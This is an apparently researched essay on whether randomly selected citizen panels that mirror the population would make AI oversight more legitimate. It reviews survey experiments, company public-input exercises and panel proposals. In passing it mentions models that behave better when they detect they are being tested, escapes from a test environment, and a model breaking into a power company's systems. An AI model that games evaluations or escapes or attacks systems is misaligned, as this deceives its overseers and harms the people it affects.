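The Dutch Citizens' Assembly on Climate matched the population on gender, education, region, age and opinion on climate change. In *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, Sipma and Jacobs designed an experiment that tells some people about the demographic match, tells others about the match in opinion, and gives a comparison group no extra information. The abstract gives no results yet. Because the assembly matched the population well, the experiment can test whether favourable facts about a panel's make-up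 increase its perceived legitimacy, whereas most of the facts in the Luxembourg experiment were unfavourable.

### Liking panels without wanting them to decide

In Germann's experiment parliament made the final decision, so his results apply to panels that advise. People may react differently to a panel whose decisions are binding. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, studied this by running identical conjoint experiments with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents watched a short video about citizen panels and read arguments about their design. They then chose the panel they preferred from each of five pairs of imaginary panels on climate change or immigration.

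People generally thought panels were an appropriate way to involve citizens in political decisions, rating them 4.85 out of 7 on average. Finland's average was lower, at 4.47, perhaps because Finns are more satisfied with their existing institutions. The table, based on the appendix to *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, shows how some features changed a panel's chance of being chosen.

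| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members agree by a clear majority instead of a narrow one | +6.2 |
| The panel is large instead of small | +5.8 |
| Politicians, officials or stakeholders sit with the citizens | +5.7 |
| The panel reaches the conclusion the respondent wanted | +5.6 |
| Its recommendation goes to a referendum instead of to politicians | +1.9 |
| Anyone can sign up, instead of a lottery choosing members | −2.7 |
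| Its decision is binding instead of a recommendation | −4.1 |

Respondents could look up a description of the lottery, which mentioned that it ensured different areas and groups were represented. Yet they preferred it to open sign-up by only 2.7 points. Getting the conclusion they wanted mattered about twice as much. In the Swedish experiments, outcomes also counted for about twice as much as procedures. Respondents preferred panels that included politicians or other insiders, although such panels resemble the public less than citizen-only panels do. Many people seem willing to accept a less representative panel to gain members with experience or influence.

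Respondents were less favourable to panels whose decisions were binding, even though they trusted panels more than politicians, with average scores of 4.53 and 3.34 out of 7. Goldberg and colleagues found more openness to binding panels among people who distrusted politicians, trusted ordinary citizens to make good decisions, or had served on a panel themselves. This doesn't show that serving changes minds, because only about 4 percent had served and people who like panels are presumably more willing to do so. Most people in all three countries still wanted panels to add to elected institutions, not replace them. Goldberg and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same mixture of sympathy and reluctance, including a survey of 15 countries by Pilet and colleagues.

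A panel that closely matched the population and advised a government on AI might therefore gain the kind of support Germann measured. It would probably lose some of that support if it could stop a release by itself. None of these experiments varied a panel's power and its match with the population together, so they don't show whether a closer match would make people more willing to give a panel power.

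### When politicians ignore the panel

A panel that only advises runs a different risk, that the government will ignore it. According to *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), the French government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37 percent.

The three researchers tested the effect of ignoring a panel. Their 1,309 respondents were Irish citizens, the subject was again a basic income, and the final decision again went against each respondent. In some versions the panel had recommended that decision, and in others it had sided with the respondent and been ignored. The table covers the versions in which parliament had the last word and shows the difference, in points out of ten, from parliament acting without a panel.

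| What happened | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament followed the panel | +1.24 | +0.80 |
| Parliament overruled the panel | +0.31 | +0.06 |

Both gains from the panel that parliament overruled could be due to chance. Ignoring the panel therefore lowered fairness by about 0.9 points and acceptance by about 0.7. In Germann's later experiment, a panel with a bias of 5 points scored 0.8 to 1.2 points lower, and one with 20 points too many people on the other side scored 1.8 lower. The samples differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that ignoring a panel does about as much damage as a small, well-publicised mismatch, and that a large bias in opinion does more.

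Respondents who lost after the panel had taken their side were no more critical than people who read that no panel had been involved. A Belgian experiment on transport policy by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere was less reassuring. A panel raised perceived fairness by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when politicians adopted all its recommendations. Germann and colleagues report that this benefit shrank when politicians rejected one of two recommendations, and shrank more when they rejected both. Germann later described the Belgian result as a reversal, with people less satisfied after a panel was ignored than they would have been without one. These studies all describe a single decision, so people might become more cynical than the experiments suggest if a government set up a panel on AI and rejected its advice year after year.

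In the Irish study, letting voters decide improved perceived fairness and acceptance more than consulting a panel did. A referendum without a panel raised perceived fairness by 1.60 points and acceptance by 1.27, even though the result went against every participant. A referendum gives every voter a say and doesn't depend on representatives who resemble the public. Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less if voters overruled a panel than if politicians did, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

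Panels had a benefit only among people who distrusted politicians, meaning those who rated their trust at 5 or lower out of 10. Among people with more trust, a panel made no difference, even when parliament followed its recommendations. This offers some hope that panels can reach disaffected citizens, but it also means that a panel on AI would probably help less in a country where most people already trust the government to regulate the technology.

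### Whether anyone would notice a mismatch

A panel's make-up can affect public opinion only if people know something about it, and most people know little about panels of any kind. In the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, 53 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Finns and 39 percent of the Irish were not at all familiar with panels. In the Irish experiment on ignored recommendations, 22 percent of respondents couldn't correctly say whether a panel had been involved in the decision they had just read about.

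Luxembourg's assembly was unusually well publicized, and the prime minister promoted it in the media. About 70 percent of survey respondents had heard of it by the time of the experiment, but on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. Although some newspapers had complained that the assembly was unrepresentative, people who know this little about an assembly are unlikely to know what share of its members have a degree.

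Germann accepts that people, even in Ireland, are unlikely to object to a bias they have never heard of. But he argues that this ignorance may not last, because as panels become more common, politicians and other political actors will learn how they work and point out their shortcomings.

The reply is plausible, since the losing side in a dispute has a reason to publicise a panel's flaws. But Germann's experiment and the Luxembourg one suggest that publicity matters less than what critics say about the gap. Accurate figures alone had little effect on the average person in Luxembourg. A critic would also say that the organisers had failed or that the panel had been biased from the start, and the Irish results show how disappointed people react to such claims.

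Germann recommends larger panels, better pay for members and a smaller demand on their time, and he mentions the more radical idea of fining people who refuse to serve. Because a bias in opinion did the most damage, he also thinks organisers should always set quotas for members' views on the policy, which they rarely do at present. Even without such a quota, members' initial views can become known, as they did in Luxembourg, where researchers gave members a questionnaire.

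## What people want from AI oversight, and what citizen panels on AI have shown

Researchers have mostly tested citizen panels on subjects people are used to debating, such as welfare and climate. AI is newer and harder to understand, and private companies build most of it. People may want something different from the bodies that oversee it, so surveys about AI help check whether the results from other fields apply.

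### Surveys on who should govern AI

Most Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI but are less sure who. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025 and weighted to match the adult population. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Of these, 48 percent answered 10 and 78 percent answered 6 or higher.

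The team then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. But some of these respondents may have chosen it because the answer they most trusted, such as independent experts or a citizen panel, wasn't listed. The question was also about who should run AI systems, not who should check the people running them. Someone could trust a partnership to operate a powerful model and still want an outside body to inspect it.

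People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. The team estimated that someone who rated monitoring 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" as a similar person who rated it 5, and nearly 40 percent lower odds of choosing private firms. People who worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

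Men also had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above". People with household incomes of at least $100,000 had about 2.9 times the odds of those with household incomes below $25,000. A committee of well-paid men might therefore recommend such a partnership without realising that many others don't share their confidence in it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about rules instead of operators. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write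 the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Government rules had an advantage of only about three points over company rules, and international rules had about the same advantage over national ones. These gaps understate people's preferences because the two proposals in a pair often shared the feature being compared. By a rough calculation, people chose a safety proposal about 61 percent of the time when it was paired with an innovation proposal, and a government proposal about 53 percent of the time when it was paired with a company one.

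The average preference for government rules was small, and it varied between countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to firms, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. International rules were popular in five countries, but the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. An international oversight body would therefore have to win over the Chinese and American publics, who were the least keen on international rules and live in the countries whose companies it would most need to influence.

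Lundgren and Tallberg also found that elites (people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job) preferred safety to innovation by a smaller margin than everyone else did. This comparison was exploratory, but it matters for appointed bodies because most of their members come from this elite. A panel of professors could value innovation more than the public does even if it had equal numbers of men and women from every region.

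The strongest evidence that Americans want experts to oversee AI comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for third-party experts to have a formal role in that oversight. In its spring 2026 US poll, *AI Governance*, 71 percent of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61 percent for technology companies, 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials. Fathom presented these figures as support for giving experts that role. Its summary does not give the sample size or the exact question, so the figures deserve more caution than RAND's.

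A January 2019 survey by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, also found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. This can be compatible with the preference for government rules among the Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, since someone can have little confidence in federal agencies and still think that companies shouldn't write their own rules.

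Fathom found broad but weak support for public participation. Only 43 percent of respondents called community input in AI decisions "very important", compared with 90 percent for child safety. When they had to choose, 53 percent preferred shared decision-making and 35 percent preferred leaving decisions to companies.

Two other conjoint experiments come closer to asking who should sit on an AI oversight body. *Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026) asked people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden which arrangements would regulate AI most effectively, and varied how far different stakeholders were involved. *Which Agency to Regulate AI?* (Rozas and Pérez-Durán) asked 1,200 people in Spain how much they would trust various designs for an EU agency. The designs varied in which member states and stakeholder groups had a place on the agency's management board and ethics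 committee, and in whether its decisions were binding. Neither study's abstract gives results.

None of these studies reports varying the age, sex, race or education of a body's members, or offering a citizen panel as an option. The effect of mirroring society on trust in AI bodies therefore has to be inferred from other fields, such as the experiments on harassment law, refugees and basic income. The inference is reasonable if the effect comes from a general sense of fairness, as it seemed to when Americans judged a committee on farm animals. It is weaker if people think AI is mainly technical and care more about members' knowledge than their backgrounds.

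### Expert panels and juries on Facebook

Facebook's moderation of posts resembles AI oversight in that a private company sets rules that millions of people have to live with. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, directly compared experts with lay people by testing four ways of deciding whether to remove a post: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts, and a jury of Facebook users.

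The researchers chose nine real posts that had divided people in an earlier survey, including posts about vaccines and political violence. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four decisions, one from each process. The researchers randomly assigned the posts and whether Facebook had supposedly removed each one or left it up, so that differences in the decisions themselves would not favor any process. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements about each process, such as that it could be trusted and that it should have the authority to decide. The combined score had a 20-point range.

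Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to do best because they are more democratic. Juries did not score clearly higher than algorithms or contractors. Agreement with the decision could change the score by up to 7.4 points, far more than any of these differences.

At the end, participants named the processes they found most and least trustworthy and most and least impartial. The table shows the percentage who named each one. Some columns add up to more than 100% because a few people named several.

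| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14 | 35 | 9 | 46 |
| Algorithm | 30 | 34 | 51 | 13 |
| Expert panel | 41 | 9 | 28 | 8 |
| Jury of users | 28 | 27 | 18 | 36 |

Thirty percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 percent thought the company would not vet jurors well enough. One participant distrusted the jurors because they were randomly chosen and "could be just about anybody", which supporters of sortition consider an advantage.

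Another participant objected that Facebook's users were mostly middle-aged and unlike younger people. Age quotas could have met that objection, but Pan and colleagues did not vary the jury's make-up, so their experiment can't show whether a jury that matched the population would have done as well as the experts. The sample was also small and better educated than the American public, and people with degrees may be more willing to trust experts.

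These results are compatible with the experiments in Ireland, where citizen panels improved people's opinion of decisions, because the alternatives differed. In Ireland the alternative was a parliament acting alone, while on Facebook it was a panel of experts. One of the Irish experiments found that panels helped only among people who distrusted politicians. Fathom's respondents also trusted independent experts far more than elected officials. A mirrored panel on AI might therefore win more acceptance than politicians but less than independent experts, though this is a guess because none of these studies compared all three.

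### What AI companies have asked the public

Companies have mostly asked the public how their models should behave, not whether to build or release them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that organises public input on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot". Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, was closer to a large online vote than to a citizen panel with expert witnesses.

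Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. With 1,000 participants, a random draw would rarely misstate a large group's share by as much as five percentage points. A serious mismatch would more likely come from who agreed to take part, or from a characteristic the organisers did not balance. The organisers' list omits education and opinions about AI. Panels often have too many graduates, and in Ireland a bias in opinion did the most damage to a panel's standing.

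To train a model on the responses, the company and its partner then had to turn them into a constitution, which is a written list of principles for the model to follow. Four of the project's leaders, two of them from Anthropic, did this together (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They arrived at 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's existing constitution (Axios, *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*, 2023).

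Anthropic then trained a new model on the public's principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a commentary on the method, notes that this model performed as well as or better than the one trained on the company's constitution. It also warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Matching the sample to the population does not solve that problem, because a group that makes up one percent of adults would have about ten of the 1,000 participants, too few to stop a rule that nearly everyone else liked.

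Huang and colleagues evaluated the models, including their political leanings. They did not test whether Americans who had not taken part came to trust Anthropic or its model more.

OpenAI's work on public input began with grants for outside experiments. The company then formed a team called Collective Alignment to build the public's views into its products, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *sharing the latest model spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

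In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries review how models behaved on subjects where people's values differ. The participants originally came from more than 50 countries, but OpenAI said they all had to be able to read English. Most people in the world don't read English well, so the group could hardly mirror humanity.

OpenAI compared the participants' preferences with the Model Spec, using its own GPT-5 Thinking model to judge which conversations were relevant to which sections. It agreed to make some changes and declined others in two areas, saying they raised practical challenges. Because it reported both decisions, outsiders can at least see that the public's views changed something and that the company kept the final say.

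Meta came closer to using real citizen panels. Rose, who worked there at the time, describes a public deliberation programme that the company built with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how firms should design AI. Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, directs the lab. Such a poll can show how discussion changes participants' opinions, but it can't show whether people who didn't take part trust Meta more.

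Rose calls the programme one of the most ambitious by any private company, but he does not say how closely the participants matched any population, what they recommended or what Meta changed as a result. Since he worked for the sponsor, his praise is weak evidence that the forums influenced its decisions.

### Panels that governments convened

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience had about 150 randomly selected members from all 27 EU countries. They met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. They discussed AI alongside social media, political transparency, citizenship education, inequality and preparation for crises. The recommendations on technology concerned reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy, so the panel provides little evidence of how lay people would oversee a frontier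 developer.

The panel guaranteed every EU country at least one member. The EU has about 450 million people, so each seat on a panel of 150 represents about three million. A strictly proportional panel would have no seat for Malta, Luxembourg or Cyprus, which each have fewer than one million people. The guarantee therefore made the panel slightly less representative of the EU's population by size. One commissioner, Michael McGrath, praised the panel for reflecting Europe's variety of "languages, experiences and points of view", which is a different aim from matching the population's proportions.

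The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience, which leaves it free to reject any of them. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president who received them, said they strengthened the Commission's commitment to democratic trust. Neither she nor McGrath cited any measurement of whether Europeans who had not taken part trusted the Commission more.

Rose lists Engaged California alongside the Snohomish assembly and the Utah panels as US efforts to bring the public into AI policy. He gives no figures for who took part or what officials did with the results. Britain is at an earlier stage. In June, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) publicised a report urging the Scottish and UK governments to hold a citizens' assembly on AI.

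Rose's main evidence that participation builds trust comes from Taiwan. He cites Tang, who found that citizens' trust rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as the government introduced new digital tools and changed how it communicated. But Taiwan also elected a new governing party in 2016 and controlled Covid-19 unusually well in 2020, and either could account for much of the rise. Many of the tools were also open to anyone, so any trust they built didn't come from participants mirroring the population.

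The published accounts of these panels and company exercises include no figures for trust among people who did not take part. Sponsors could collect them fairly easily by surveying the public while a panel is still meeting, as researchers did in Luxembourg, and ideally again after accepting or rejecting its recommendations.

### When the company commissions the panel

A company that commissions a panel on its own conduct can gain legitimacy without giving up any power. Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, has made this objection to the work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that she asked whether panels commissioned by the organisations they are meant to govern can ever provide genuine democratic oversight, or whether they are "sophisticated forms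 of legitimacy-seeking".

One of her complaints is that the laboratories set the agenda. People who join an exercise to pick rules for a chatbot can ask for a more honest or cautious chatbot, but they can't use it to ask the company to stop training more powerful models. The company can then truthfully report that 1,000 representative Americans helped to write its rules, even though it never asked them whether it should keep training more powerful models, which worried some of them most.

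Chwalisz also objects that the public's input does not bind the companies. Suppose a panel proposes 20 changes, 17 of which the company had already planned. If the company adopts those 17 and rejects the three that would cost it money, it can announce that it accepted 85 percent of the public's proposals, even though the panel changed nothing. The share of proposals adopted is therefore a poor measure of a panel's influence. A better sign would be a costly change that the company had previously opposed.

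Her last complaint is that the companies' exercises have relied on online formats and narrow samples, and have sometimes filtered out people who know little about AI. This filter makes the discussion easier but excludes many people who are affected by AI without choosing to use it. For example, a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set shifts may never have used a chatbot. A sample that leaves out such workers could still match the country on age, gender, income and region.

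The Facebook experiment suggests that many people would not notice a sponsor's influence. A quarter of the participants thought paid contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16 percent worried the company could build its biases into an algorithm. Only 2 percent raised a similar concern about expert panels, and 2 percent about juries. Yet the participants knew little about how either group was chosen, and a platform could easily choose the members of both. If people react similarly to AI panels, a panel could improve a company's reputation even if the company controlled its membership and agenda.

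Sponsors and organisers answer that these exercises give the public influence over decisions that companies would otherwise make alone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles let the public steer a model's behaviour directly and make democratic oversight easier. Other training methods rely on many separate judgements by paid workers, which outsiders can't easily inspect. This is a good reply on transparency, since anyone can compare the public's 75 principles with the company's 58 and ask why they differ.

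Anthropic also claims that its method increases representation and accountability. The claim about representation is fair, because 1,000 Americans gained a say, but the claim about accountability is weaker, because the participants could not punish Anthropic for ignoring their principles. OpenAI at least gave some explanation when it listed the changes it declined. But OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also says that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how models behave, which is a large claim for an exercise whose results the company is free to reject.

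A more modest defence is that these are early experiments. Anthropic called its work "very preliminary" and said it hoped others would learn from its failures as well as its successes. Without the project, the company would probably have written all of its model's principles itself. Chwalisz accepts part of this defence. She calls the companies' experiments important building blocks, but objects to treating them as a substitute for democratic governance.

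Rose argues that companies also have a commercial reason to listen, because public anxiety about AI can slow adoption of their products. That gives them a reason to fix what bothers their customers, but less reason to accept a recommendation that would delay a profitable model, especially if a panel with no power to cause delays would reassure the public just as well. A consortium like the one that grew out of Meta's programme makes it harder for any single company to control the questions, but its members still share an interest in avoiding strict limits.

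Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they commission panels on their own policies, though voters can remove a government but not a company's management. The experiments on ignored recommendations also suggest that a sponsor can lose much of the goodwill it gained from a panel if people learn that it rejected the panel's advice. To answer Chwalisz's objection, a company could let an outside organisation choose the questions and draw the members. It could also promise in advance to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer keep a subject off the agenda or reject a recommendation without explanation.

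## Which decisions about frontier AI a mirrored panel could take

Even if a company let outsiders choose a panel's members and questions, the panel would still have to be competent, and few people drawn by lot have ever read the results of an AI safety test. Some supporters of citizen panels, citing a mathematical theorem, answer that a varied group can solve problems better than more able people who all think alike.

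### Whether variety can beat ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page published the theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), and Landemore later used it in her book *Democratic Reason* to defend rule by the many. In Hong and Page's model, every possible solution to a problem has a score, and one solution scores highest. A problem solver starts from some solution and moves to better ones until she can't find a better one. Members of a team take turns improving the latest solution until none of them can improve it further.

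Suppose a laboratory is considering four repairs to a leaky test environment. The repairs would stop 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of escapes, respectively. Two engineers, Mia and Tom, use different methods. The table shows where each engineer would end up from each starting point.

| Starting repair | Mia alone | Tom alone | Mia and Tom together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
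| 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | 93.75 | 75 | 100 |

Mia is the better engineer, but Tom sees the one improvement she misses. A second engineer who thought exactly like Mia would add nothing, because both would get stuck at 75.

The theorem extends this to large teams, under four main conditions:

- No single solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
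- Someone in the population can improve any solution except the best one.
- One type of solver does better on average than every other type.
- The team is large, and the pool of candidates is much larger.

A team drawn at random will then outperform an equally large team of the best individuals. In a big enough pool, the best individuals all think alike, so a team of them consists entirely of Mias. If half the pool thinks like Mia and half like Tom, three Mias average 93.75, the same as one Mia. A random team of three includes both types three times out of four and averages 96.1. A random team of two averages only 92.2, less than the Mias, so the team has to be large enough.

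Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a ring, each with a random score up to 100. Each solver could check solutions at three set distances ahead. Teams of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5, compared with about 92.6 for teams of the ten best. The best solvers tended to check similar distances, so they got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She thought the theorem was close to trivial, because its conditions guarantee that the random team includes every type of solver while the best team is many copies of one. She also argued that the simulation showed only that randomness is useful in a search, which computer scientists already knew. She saw no clear connection between its numbers and human abilities.

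Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the random teams succeeded because their members used different methods, and that random selection was only a way of getting that variety. The objection that the result is trivial is harder to answer, but a simple result can still be useful. A laboratory that hired the ten applicants with the highest scores on a single test might well end up with ten people who use the same methods.

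*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports a more serious limit. In Hong and Page's simulation the scores were random, so a solver's success on one problem was little guide to success on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the problems less random, skill carried over between them, and teams of the best solvers could beat random teams. AI safety testing is probably like this, since someone who has found dangerous flaws in three models is likely to find them in a fourth.

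The model also assumes that everyone on the team recognises a better solution as soon as someone proposes it, so a member with no ideas of her own does no harm. On a real panel, she might be unable to tell a repair that stops every escape from one that stops three quarters of them, but would still have a vote. The model leaves out disagreements about values too, because everyone scores solutions the same way. The theorem is therefore a better argument for hiring engineers with varied methods than for replacing engineers with a cross-section of the public.

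Matching the public on age, sex and region also does not ensure that members solve problems differently. Hong and Page distinguished identity diversity, such as differences in sex or ethnicity, from functional diversity, or differences in how people picture a problem and search for answers. Three programmers of different ages and races might approach a security flaw in the same way if they trained at the same company, while a cryptographer, a nuclear inspector and a fraud investigator might each approach it differently even if all were 55-year-old women from the same city.

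The two kinds of diversity overlap when a problem depends on how people live. A night nurse may know that tired colleagues copy a chatbot's dosage advice without checking it, which an engineer might not think to test for. But the theorem gives no reason to match the public's proportions. One person who knows about this habit is enough to raise the problem, and Mansbridge made the same point about perspectives in general.

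### What experts can do that a panel can't

Experts know which tests to ask for. For example, some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, so an evaluator may compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a disguised one. A lay member could understand this comparison once someone explained it, but she would be unlikely to ask for it unprompted.

Lay people have made decisions about frightening science before. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one species to another. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had already recommended, according to Observer's *When the Future Came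 to City Hall* (2026). This suggests that non-specialists can reach a sensible decision on a technical subject. Since scientists had already reached much the same conclusion, the board's contribution may have been public acceptance, though Observer cites no measurement of it. Because the city appointed the board, the case provides little evidence about panels chosen by lottery.

Cambridge could also take its time, because the laboratory didn't exist yet. When an AI system is already attacking other people's computers, somebody has to respond within hours. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes parallel citizen juries on safety, economic change and other aspects of advanced AI, argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. Calling back trained members would be faster than recruiting new ones, but they would still have to take time off work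 and catch up on what had changed. Davies mentions that an expert group could also save time by paying existing panels to consider AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate could look at AI's environmental impact.

DemocracyNext sees some value in slowness, because deliberation might delay decisions just long enough for legitimacy and safety to get proper attention. That is a good argument for taking time over a rule that will last for years, but it would not justify leaving a dangerous system running until the panel next meets.

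Keeping secrets is also harder for a large panel. Suppose each person who learns how a model broke into a power company has a 1 percent chance of leaking the method. The chance of a leak would be about 5 percent for a committee of five (1 − 0.99^5) and about 33 percent for a panel of 40. A government could admit only people who passed a security check, but such checks often look at foreign ties, debts and criminal records. They would exclude some groups more than others, so the panel would no longer mirror society.

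The panel could instead see a summary with the dangerous details removed. American courts do something similar when a judge lets prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary. Whoever writes the summary then has considerable influence over the verdict.

Lay members depend on their briefers even when nothing is secret. Experts also depend on developers for access, but an evaluator would probably ask about a day missing from the records of a ten-day training run. A panel could reduce its dependence by hiring its own adviser and hearing from briefers who disagree. Organisers could also give each half of a panel a different briefing team and compare the votes to see whether the briefers influenced them. They would need a large panel, because the difference between a 14 to 6 vote in one half and an 8 to 12 vote in the other could easily be due to chance.

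### A council to choose model constitutions

The most detailed recent proposal for the United States avoids several of these difficulties by giving the panel a narrow task. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a nationally representative group of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose among constitutions for AI models.

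Members would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions but would not write them. AI companies, nonprofits and university programmes could submit constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and evaluate models trained on them. If AI changed enough to make a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

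Developers could ignore the Council, but then their models would not qualify for federal contracts. Frazier expects few to give up that business. He also expects large companies and other customers to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the Council's influence beyond the government.

The task suits lay people because it is mostly about values and doesn't require a quick decision. Each new group of members could also keep, amend or replace what the last one chose, so the council could correct a bad choice. Its main weakness is that it would depend on experts in government and industry to prepare the training material, and on CAISI to vet that material, assess the submissions and advise when to reopen the choice. Frazier gives CAISI no power to select constitutions, but members who had learned the subject from CAISI might rarely disagree with it.

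Offering three constitutions also weakens the Council's control. A developer could adopt whichever one was least demanding, and if that were its own submission, it might not have to change anything. But three choices could protect minorities if members used a proportional voting method such as the single transferable vote, under which any 26 members who agreed could secure one of the three. If members voted on each constitution separately, 51 of them could pick all three. Neither voting method would let the Council decide whether a company may train a more powerful model.

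### An assembly as a witness

The global assembly that Landemore and Tang proposed in September has the much larger purpose of helping rivals slow down together. They describe two races, one between American companies and one between the United States and China. Each race makes the other harder to stop, because American companies and officials argue that binding rules would let China win.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he expects the others to desert.

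Suppose there are two countries, and a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the other will too (10 × 0.6 = 6). Evidence that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 percent would change its decision without any threat or world government. Landemore and Tang think such assurance needs a way to verify that each side is keeping its promise and a witness whom every side believes.

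The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while its rival slowed down were worth 12 to a country, each country would do better to race however much it trusted the other. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness could solve. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the country in the lead. A government may not agree if it doubts the danger or expects a lead to give it lasting military superiority.

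Even in a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, an assembly of lay people would need evaluators to inspect data centres for it. The assembly could improve on the present arrangement by choosing the evaluators and setting the thresholds they apply, which the companies now do themselves. But the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, might not believe the assembly just because it resembled humanity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Officials in Washington might suspect that Chinese members were under pressure from Beijing, and Chinese officials might have similar doubts about members from American allies. Both governments might prefer professional inspectors, like those who check nuclear sites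 for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### A faster and a slower assembly

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had made an earlier case for global deliberation. By August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, worried that there might not be enough time to do it properly. She proposed three stages:

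1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies would meet, ideally alongside referendums, and a global citizens' assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

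The first stage is technically plausible. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But users decide for themselves whether to take part, and adding more of them wouldn't bring in people without internet access. Landemore concedes that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That reply depends on the later stages happening. Women eventually won the vote and could change the laws, but people missed by a chatbot survey would have no similar power over the companies.

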